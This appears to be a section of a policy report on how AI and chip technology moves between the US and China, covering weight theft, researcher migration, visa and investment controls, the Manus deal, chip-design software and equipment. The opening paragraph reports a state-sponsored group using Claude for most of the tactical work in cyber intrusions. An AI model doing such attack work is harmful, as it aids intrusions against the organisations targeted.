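AI may reduce the human work that theft requires. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few intrusions succeeded. They add that AI-run campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

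Fixing those weaknesses would not be enough against a determined state. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels. They thought the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states, would take years to reach and need help from government security agencies.

To protect its weights, a developer would generally have to keep few copies, let very few people or programs read them, encrypt them even while in use, and watch for dishonest staff. It could also limit how fast data leaves the servers. An answer is usually a few kilobytes of text, so a cap of one megabyte per second might barely affect customers on a small server, but a theft that would otherwise take three hours would take 16 days. These measures hinder the developer's own researchers, who need to move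 and modify weights to improve the model, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to delay these measures.

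## Researchers, universities and talent programmes

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't get the judgement of the people who trained it, much of which is tacit. Bad data and a faulty chip can look alike on a graph of a training run, but an engineer who has seen many failures can often tell them apart. Papers mostly describe the run that worked. Meta was unusual in publishing its logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, and the accompanying paper reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures.

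In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had built a working one from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Copying without such contact is probably easier in AI, because a copied program does the same thing for whoever runs it. But leading companies now publish less about how they train their models, so people who know how it is done are worth more to a rival.

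### How know-how moves

Many researchers acquire AI expertise by studying abroad. Yang Zhilin took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before he returned to China and co-founded Moonshot, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Researchers learn more about large training runs by working at a leading company, since few universities can afford such runs. The employer can sue over stolen files, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge and skill.

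Researchers in joint laboratories learn techniques by working side by side. Georgia Tech and Tianjin University developed a graphene semiconductor together and published the result in 2024. Anyone can read the paper, but the students in the laboratory also learned how to make the material. Later that year, Georgia Tech announced that it would leave their joint institute in Shenzhen, almost four years after the United States put Tianjin University on the Entity List. People learn less technique at conferences, but a conversation there can save a team a month of work on an idea that others have already found doesn't work.

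China also pays experts abroad to move there. It launched the Thousand Talents programme in 2008, and *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) reports that by 2018 the programme had brought in more than 7,000 experts, mostly overseas Chinese, about 100 of them top AI researchers. Young Thousand Talents, a branch for scientists under 40, offers income subsidies and start-up grants, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. Cities run their own schemes, and *The Evolution of China’s Foreign Talent Policy* describes several in Beijing. After American investigators began looking into Thousand Talents, Chinese officials stopped publicising it. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, or roughly $420,000 to $700,000.

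### Recruitment, hidden ties and espionage

Most of this recruitment is legal. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to run large language model development at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok (InfoCom, *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες*, 2026). ByteDance hired him openly, and no law generally stops a researcher from taking such a job if he doesn't take his employer's secrets with him.

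In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about his part in Thousand Talents and his ties to a university in Wuhan. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. His sentence included six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen, so the prosecution did not keep his expertise out of China.

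Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used academic exchange as cover for spying. He arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing and later asked him for confidential details of the company's jet engines. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The invitation looked much like any other academic invitation, which is why governments are tempted to restrict academic exchange as a whole.

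### The controls on people

| Control | What it restricts | Does it exempt research meant for publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export licences | Releasing controlled technology or source code to foreign employees and students | Mostly yes |
| The 2020 visa proclamation | Entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain past affiliations | No |
| Disclosure rules | Federal grants to scientists who hide foreign posts or money | No |
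| The US-China science agreement | Cooperation between government agencies | Universities do not need the agreement to work together |

An employer who applies for a work visa for a foreign engineer usually has to state whether the job will require a deemed-export licence. AI research jobs generally do not. The rules exclude work that researchers intend to publish, and even secret training methods are mostly not on the control list. The June 2026 order that covered Anthropic's foreign staff was a brief exception. The rules matter more for chip design, but when BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements and asked companies for their views. Older controls on chip technology can still apply.

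The visa proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt, and so are people in fields that officials consider harmless. The government does not publish a list of the institutions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Because the restriction depends on applicants' past affiliations, it may exclude a student who wants to write public papers on language models but admit one who wants to work on secret models. US policy has also been erratic. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", and three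 months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

The US enforces disclosure rules through research grants. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not declared foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90 per cent had a connection with China. A presidential memorandum in 2021 set common disclosure rules for federal agencies, and a 2022 law barred participants in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. Companies such as OpenAI do not depend on these awards, so the rules hardly affect frontier AI.

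The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, cite a count of 77 cases. Many of these involved academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, wrote that the initiative had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets going to China. That is unsurprising for the academic cases, since universities publish most of their research. The department ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. The House of Representatives voted to revive it in September 2024, but the Senate did not act.

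The United States and China signed their science agreement in 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research, and the US government said the agreement would not help to develop critical and emerging technologies such as AI. American professors can still write papers with colleagues in China.

The SAFE Research Act would deny federal research money to scientists who had recently collaborated with certain Chinese institutions, even on published work. The House included it in its defence bill in 2025, but negotiators removed it from the final text. The Stop CCP VISAs Act, introduced in March 2025, would end student visas for all Chinese citizens. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

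### What recruitment and suspicion did to research

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the first four cohorts of Young Thousand Talents, from 2011 to 2013. Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* summarises the results. They compared 399 scientists who accepted with 73 who refused:

| Before the move | Accepted | Refused |
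|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post overseas | 14% | 89% |
| Average annual research grants | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The programme attracted good scientists but often failed to recruit the best. Those who returned published 27 per cent more papers than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually marks the head of a laboratory. After adjustment for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4. China seems to have gained a good deal from giving young scientists money and students, as well as from what they had learned abroad. However, returnees had their clearest advantage in chemistry and the life sciences, which need expensive laboratories, and a count of papers is a poor measure of the ability to train a frontier model.

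Jia and colleagues measured the cost of the NIH investigations to American science. They compared 35,140 US life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first:

effect = (China group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

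Citations fell in both groups, because newer papers have had less time to be cited. The fall was 0.96 log points for the China group and 0.87 for the other, a difference of about 9 per cent. Adjusting for each scientist's record and background gave an estimate of about 10 per cent. The number of medical papers fell by only 2 per cent, so the scientists published nearly as much, but other researchers used their work less. The pandemic could explain part of this if it disrupted work with China more than work with other countries, though the decline began in 2019.

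Flynn and colleagues applied the same method to science and engineering more broadly, drawing on published CVs and a database of papers. After 2016, students with Chinese names became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who enrolled became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Researchers with Chinese names in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive. The changes began before the main restrictions and also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries, so Flynn and colleagues blame perceived hostility more than formal rules.

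*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports responses from 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, collected between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists were probably more likely to respond, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, and many who had thought about leaving may not do so. The paper also found that the number returning to China each year had been rising well before 2018 and then rose faster in most fields, but was still very small compared with the number who stayed.

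### Where AI researchers work

The latest data come from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), in which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. China employed 40.6 per cent of them, up from 27.1 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

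US restrictions account for only part of the reversal. InfoCom reports that the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 46 to 57 per cent, and the share of those graduates who work in China from 57 to 69 per cent. Taken together, these figures mean that Chinese graduates working in China went from about 26 to 39 per cent of all authors. If the proportion of graduates staying in China had remained at its 2022 level, the figure would still have reached 32 per cent. About half of the increase therefore came from China educating more of the world's top researchers, which US visa policy did not cause. The restrictions can explain only part of the other half, because Chinese AI companies now also pay salaries close to Silicon Valley's.

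Conference authors are also an imperfect sample of the people who build frontier models. American companies keep much of their best work secret, so a count of NeurIPS papers probably understates the US share.

Chinese AI researchers who already have careers in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the country and ten had gone back to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That period included the visa proclamation and most of the China Initiative.

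The pattern may be different for newcomers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year alone, which means about half of the fall came in the last year. The count includes people from every country, so controls aimed at China cannot be the only cause. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* cautions that many people in the Carnegie data chose where to study or work before the latest visa limits.

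Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's study for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers the 356 people who wrote seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among authors who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70 per cent had ended up in China. This is compatible with Sheehan's figure of 87 per cent staying in America. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so they would have missed nearly everyone who moved to the United States and stayed. Their data are better evidence that China can train a capable team at home than of how many researchers return from abroad.

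### Whether restriction helps China

Critics argue that restrictions send talent to the rival and slow the country that imposes them. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, says that overly broad barriers would drive top researchers towards China. Johnston and Zegart suggested in earlier work that visa limits could speed up China's domestic training of researchers.

The second half of this objection has better support than the first. Flynn and colleagues found lower output among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, but little or no decline among researchers in China who had relied on American science. They also found that many of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, so China did not always gain the students the United States lost.

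A restriction increases China's lag only if it slows China more than it slows the United States. Flynn's results suggest that the tensions did the opposite. Jia and colleagues found that the fields hit hardest by the NIH investigations grew more slowly in both countries, which is a little less discouraging for supporters of restriction. But that is only a correlation in the life sciences, and it doesn't show that China slowed more than the United States.

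AI research in the United States could suffer more than these studies suggest, because it relies heavily on Chinese researchers. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China, and Ma found that the share had since risen by about four points. But most of these studies concern academics, while companies do most frontier AI work and can pay much more to keep people. A control that discouraged many Chinese students from coming would probably harm the United States more than China, though perhaps not for several years, because new students take time to become useful researchers.

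### A few people with rare know-how

Supporters of controls can reply that averages are the wrong measure. If a handful of specialists know how to solve the hardest problems, losing one of them may matter more than losing hundreds of graduate students.

Early computer weather forecasting offers a precedent. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes how a small group of researchers set the pace. One of them, Carl-Gustaf Rossby, moved from the United States to Sweden, which in 1954 became the first country to issue routine computer forecasts. A more recent case, in chipmaking, is Liang Mong-song, who worked for TSMC and Samsung before joining SMIC, China's leading foundry, in 2017. In a 2020 resignation letter, he wrote that his team had developed five generations of technology in about three years, work that would take most companies more than ten. This is his own account, and SMIC also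 needed foreign machines. But China has since recruited former ASML engineers to work on lithography, so it evidently values people with such experience.

DeepSeek provides some support too. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had careers entirely in China, compared with more than half of the authors whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace. Experience abroad seems more common among the company's core researchers, although some of it was brief. In Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, 63 per cent of the contributors with American ties had spent only a year in the United States.

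Most existing controls do not target these specialists. The visa proclamation keeps out students before they have learned anything rare. Senior people at American laboratories are often citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. The October 2022 chip controls came closer, because they forbade Americans and permanent residents to help Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. No comparable rule generally stops an American from training language models for ByteDance. Employers in California cannot do much either, because the state refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Even a year's wait under such an agreement would make much of a researcher's knowledge out of date.

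Because specialists matter so much, the United States should also avoid driving them away. In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over suspected communist ties. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and he now directs an institute in Beijing devoted to general AI. Xie and colleagues treat his return as part of an exodus that the China Initiative caused, but China also offered him a lot. InfoCom, using recruiters' figures, reports that more than 30 senior researchers moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. If the reply about specialists is right, those 30 matter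 a lot despite being few, and persuading such people to stay would do more to preserve the American lead than turning away students.

### China's own travel limits

China is also trying to keep its specialists. In 2025 it advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, and by May 2026 it was requiring some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for any foreign travel, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel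 curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These limits make it harder for American companies to hire the people who built DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. They could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going home, since senior staff in Beijing may now need permission to travel, even for a family holiday. Young engineers who want an international career have a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. China has introduced generous research grants and a visa for foreign scientists, but it still attracts few of them. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way. The ratio appears to exclude returning Chinese researchers, who are still China's main source of foreign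 experience.

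## Investment, joint ventures and design licences

A company can license its technology abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer even if a travel ban keeps its engineers in Beijing. The kind of contract determines which authority can object.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The buyer gets the designs, the files and usually the staff | The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) for American targets; China's investment security review for Chinese ones |
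| Venture investment | The start-up gets advice and contacts as well as money; the investor sees its plans | The US Treasury, for American investors |
| Joint venture | The local partner's staff learn by working with the foreign company's | BIS, if controlled technology changes hands; the Treasury in some sectors; Chinese regulators |
| Foreign research centre | Local staff learn the parent company's methods and can take them to another employer | The same authorities, but most research needs no licence |
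| Design or software licence | The customer can use the product, and learns as much as the licensor discloses | BIS |

Research centres are hard to police because most of what their staff learn is not controlled. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 four of its researchers published a method that made very deep neural networks practical to train, which developers everywhere adopted. Jiang Daxin, who had worked at the laboratory, later founded StepFun, one of the six companies that US agencies accused of distillation in September 2026. Microsoft also benefited, because it owned the laboratory's inventions and could hire people who might never have moved to America.

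### Buying American companies

CFIUS can attach conditions to a foreign takeover or advise the president to block it. In September 2017 President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, a fund backed by Chinese state money, from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American maker of programmable chips, for $1.3 billion. A 2018 law extended the committee's reviews to some small stakes in companies with critical technologies. An early draft would also have covered American companies that contributed technology to joint ventures abroad. Companies such as IBM objected, and Congress left those transfers to export controls.

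Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, though Beijing's own limits on money leaving the country explain part of the fall. Takeovers are easier to control than most of the other arrangements, because lawyers and bankers have to document them and the committee can act before the buyer sees the files.

### Technology in exchange for market access

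China has often required foreign companies to work with a Chinese partner to enter its market. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, have to sell cloud computing there through Chinese operators that hold the licences. In 2017 Amazon sold its Beijing data-centre equipment to its partner, Sinnet, but kept the rights to its software.

The US Trade Representative investigated such practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The findings, published in March 2018, made four complaints:

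- China used ownership limits and official approvals to press foreign companies into giving technology to Chinese partners.
- Its licensing rules put foreign owners of technology on worse terms than Chinese owners.
- The state directed and financed purchases of American companies to obtain their technology.
- It supported break-ins to American companies' computer networks.

The United States then imposed tariffs on Chinese goods. In a white paper that September, China replied that no Chinese law required foreign companies to hand over technology, and that the companies had signed their contracts voluntarily and profited from them. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs broke trade rules, but it did not have to decide whether China had forced anyone to transfer technology. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

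China was mostly right about what its statutes said, but a company that can enter a market only through a joint venture has limited freedom to refuse one. Officials could also apply pressure orally, leaving no record. In a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, 19 per cent of companies said someone in China had asked them to transfer technology in the past year. The American complaint about licensing was plainly justified. Chinese rules made foreign licensors liable if their technology infringed someone else's rights, and stopped them from claiming improvements that a Chinese customer made. China repealed those rules in 2019, and a new investment law barred officials from forcing technology transfers by administrative means.

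The policy may have benefited China less than either side assumed. Jie Bai and colleagues studied foreign carmakers, which had to form joint ventures to produce in China, and found that Chinese companies picked up their partners' strengths, partly through workers who changed jobs. But ownership ties explained only about 8 per cent of the improvement in the Chinese companies' own cars between 2001 and 2014. The policy is even less useful in frontier AI, because China cannot trade market access for technology with a company like Anthropic that refuses to sell there.

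### American money in Chinese AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in 17 per cent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. The US government worries about the help that comes with the money, such as introductions to customers and advice on hiring. The Treasury has restricted such investments since 2 January 2025, and Congress wrote the restrictions into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act).

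*No Quantum Of Solace* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes how the present rules sort AI investments into three groups. The rules ban investment in any system that is for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Investors may invest in systems for certain other uses, or systems that took more than 10^23 operations to train, but must notify the Treasury. All other AI investments are outside the programme.

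DeepSeek V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which would put it in the notification group on computing power alone. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates of about 2 × 10^25 for the largest Chinese training runs, so the existing ban covers the developers of those models. However, investors may struggle to apply the test because many developers do not publish how much computing power they used.

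In October 2026 the Treasury proposed banning investment in Chinese companies that develop AI systems of any size, including those that build products on someone else's model. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026), the proposal covers joint ventures and new operations abroad as well as share purchases, and it adds Russia, where the United States has prohibited new American investment since 2022. Investors who break the rules could face a fine of twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could make them sell. Comments are due by 7 December, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

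Americans could still buy publicly traded shares, as K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out, so the ban would fall mostly on private companies. An American fund could own shares in Alibaba, which trades in New York, but could not join a funding round for a small start-up that makes an AI booking service. This exception makes some sense if the aim is to withhold advice and contacts, but less if it is to withhold money from the strongest developers.

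### Manus and Meta

Investment rules depend on which country a company belongs to, and both governments found this hard to determine for the developer of Manus. Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and bookings with little supervision. Its developer started in China, then moved to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving Chinese customers, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

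The American venture firm Benchmark invested in the company in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment because of the company's move to Singapore. The proposed rule would make such reviews easier to justify by taking into account where a company does most of its business and whether anyone in China can direct its management.

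In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion. China's economic planning agency announced on 27 April 2026 that the investment security office had prohibited the deal and ordered the companies to reverse it. By then, Meta had built Manus's technology into its own systems and Benchmark had received its share of the price, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Beijing also reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China, which gave it leverage over the company despite its Singapore address.

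Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, and in June the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August that Tencent and other former shareholders had bought it back. Manus has been independent again since 1 September. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) reported that Manus announced in October that it had raised more than $500 million, and that earlier press reports had valued it at $4 billion, twice Meta's purchase price. The founders have since appeared at a product launch in Singapore, and the company is now developing products for China.

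Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned from Manus's code even if Meta deleted it. But China kept the team and the business, and its draft export rules of October 2026 would require a licence for similar changes of control. The effect on the race to build frontier models was probably small, since Manus built its agent on other companies' models.

### Whether investment limits have slowed anyone

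No good public evidence shows that American investment limits have delayed any Chinese AI developer. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, but this figure counts deals that investors reported, not projects that failed for lack of money. American venture capital was already leaving China when the rules took effect, partly because Beijing had cracked down on its technology companies in 2021.

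The best-known cases suggest that Chinese developers can find investors outside the United States. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund and did not depend on American venture capital. Chinese firms led Manus's October funding round, which also included HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital.

Chan told Congress that Chinese companies are short of capital, so a limit on investment could still matter to a developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power. But China's own actions may be deterring some foreign investment. According to The Decoder, investors warn that Chinese orders like the one against Manus could scare off foreign backers.

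### What chip-design software does

Governments have more power over technology that a customer has to keep renewing, and chip-design software is the clearest example. An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, far too many for people to arrange by hand. Engineers write a description of what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns it into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, describe the main steps:

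1. Synthesis software converts the description into logic gates, the small circuits that carry out basic operations.
2. Place-and-route software positions the gates and wires them together, which takes two to three months of repeated attempts.
3. Signoff software checks whether signals will arrive on time and whether every part will get enough power.
4. Physical verification software compares the layout with the foundry's rules, of which there are more than 25,000 for a 3-nanometre process.

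Engineers also simulate the chip to find mistakes, and this testing takes up most of the design time. An error found only after manufacture can cost $50 million to $100 million and delay an advanced chip by six to 12 months. One bad chip could therefore set back a company with poor software by as long as China's best models lag behind America's.

Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German company's subsidiary based in the United States, had 74 per cent of the world market for chip-design software in 2024, according to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. It cites a report that puts their share in China above 80 per cent. Foundries reinforce this position by requiring designers to use particular programs for the final checks. Designers also rarely switch because replacing one program means repeating every later step.

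### The restrictions of May 2025

Since 2022, the United States has controlled software for designing gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses in its 2-nanometre process. In late May 2025 BIS greatly broadened its controls by sending all three suppliers "is-informed" letters, like the one Anthropic received a year later. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that Cadence's letter required a licence for transactions with any party in China, not just named customers. The letter cited the risk of military use.

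Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). It reportedly told staff in China to halt sales and services and stop taking orders (Tom's Hardware, *Chip design software giant pauses China sales and suspends financial guidance*). BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July.

In April, China had suspended exports of rare earths and magnets that American manufacturers needed. In the settlement, China agreed to review export applications for controlled items, and the United States agreed to cancel its corresponding measures. Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes a source familiar with the US government's discussions as saying Washington had "escalated to de-escalate". On this account, officials imposed the controls to trade them away.

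The controls could not have caused much delay. The restrictions on Synopsys lasted 34 days, so even a company that stopped all design work would have lost only about five weeks of the one to two years it takes to design an advanced chip. Software already installed in China also kept working. But Chinese designers learned that the US government could cut them off without notice, which gave them a reason to try Chinese software even after access returned.

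### Why updates give a supplier leverage

Kirkland notes that the letters barred updates, patches and other services. A designer could have continued an existing project for a while, but would have had more trouble as foundries revised their processes, because an old copy of the software lacks the rules for a new process. EDA companies start working with foundries on the necessary files about two years before production begins.

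The licences also expire. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that customers used to buy the software outright, with an optional annual maintenance fee, but most now pay for a fixed period and lose access when they stop paying. A longer ban could therefore have disabled installed software too, if BIS had treated renewals as exports. Customers similarly depend on the makers of lithography machines for repairs.

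A supplier has less power over a licensee once it has handed over a complete design. From 2016 the American chipmaker AMD licensed a server processor design to joint ventures in China for $293 million plus royalties. The Commerce Department put AMD's partners on the Entity List in 2019, and AMD gave them no newer designs. But Hygon, one of the ventures, already had the original design and went on to develop more server processors. It now also sells AI accelerators.

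A determined company can keep designing chips even after it loses software updates. The American EDA suppliers cut off Huawei after the United States added it to the Entity List in 2019. In 2023 Huawei said that it and Chinese partners had developed EDA tools for 14-nanometre and older processes. The same year, it released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. It is unclear what software Huawei's engineers used to design the processor, but they did so without official support.

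### China's own design software

TrendForce estimates that Chinese suppliers met just over 10 per cent of China's demand for EDA software in 2024. They do better with older processes than with advanced ones, partly because software companies must work closely with foundries to support a new process, and China has no foundry at the frontier.

Empyrean, a leading Chinese supplier of chip-design software, is buying companies to fill gaps in verification, place-and-route and logic optimisation, according to Li's *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (2026). Qiyunfang, a company with ties to Huawei, said in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers used its tools. Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* cautions that nobody has verified that number. It also describes a Peking University prototype for chips that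 stack their logic in layers, which shortened the wiring by 30 per cent in its developers' own tests. Another company, SEIDA, promised software to correct optical distortions in chip patterns by early 2024 but has said little publicly since.

Reinsch and Junusova, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, see a slow decline in the American share of the market. But they consider labour shortages and poor enforcement of export controls more serious than China's efforts to replace American tools. This conclusion deserves some weight because it runs against the interest of the equipment and design-software companies that helped pay for the paper, which would benefit from a warning that controls are driving customers away.

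Foundry controls also limit what Chinese designers can do with American software. Holland & Knight report that since 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging companies in any country have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised. A Chinese company with a full set of Synopsys tools therefore cannot simply have TSMC make its AI chip. Restricting the software would mainly slow chips that Chinese foundries can make, because the foundry controls already block the others.

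### Arm and RISC-V

A processor also needs an instruction set, the basic commands its software can use. The British company Arm owns one of the most widely used. It licenses finished processor cores to some customers and sells others the right to design their own cores that run Arm software. When the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Arm suspended business with it for several months, but Huawei kept using a version of the instruction set it had already licensed. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to offer Alibaba its most powerful server cores because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

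Chip designers don't need Arm's permission if they use RISC-V, a free instruction set that anyone may build a processor with. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010. The organisation that maintains the standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about American restrictions. In 2023, some members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to limit American work on RISC-V with China. But the specifications are outside the export regulations because they are public.

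Chinese companies use RISC-V. Alibaba announced a RISC-V server core, the C930, in 2025. In July of that year, Nvidia said it would adapt CUDA, the software that runs its AI chips, to work with RISC-V processors.

But a free instruction set is only a specification. Alibaba still had to design the core, check it with EDA software and find a foundry to make it. RISC-V also replaces a fairly small part of what an AI developer needs. Huawei's AI chips do most of their calculations in cores with Huawei's own instruction set, and use an ordinary processor mainly to load data and schedule work. If Arm refused every Chinese customer, companies would have to rewrite a lot of server software, but Huawei could keep making AI chips as long as it had a foundry.

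## Chipmaking equipment

Even a Chinese company with its own chip design and instruction set needs a foundry with the right machines. Foundries build chips in layers on a silicon wafer, starting with the transistors and then adding the wiring that connects them. For each layer they repeat roughly the same steps:

1. **Deposition.** A machine lays a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the wafer.
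2. **Lithography.** A second machine coats the film with photoresist. The lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a patterned plate called a mask and projects the pattern onto the coating.
3. **Etching.** A chemical washes away part of the coating, and reactive gases remove the film that it no longer protects.
4. **Inspection.** Instruments measure the pattern and look for defects, so that engineers can correct a fault before it ruins more wafers.

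An advanced processor has dozens of layers and takes months to make. The fast memory beside it goes through the same steps on similar machines.

American and Japanese companies lead in deposition, etching and inspection. ASML in the Netherlands dominates lithography, followed by Nikon and Canon in Japan. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a 2019 paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called lithography the primary chokepoint in China's AI chip supply chain and the other machines secondary ones. That judgement has held up. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, but lithography seems to have contributed little to the rise. An industry executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own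 ASML?* called Chinese lithography tools "still a blank spot".

### One EUV exposure or several DUV exposures

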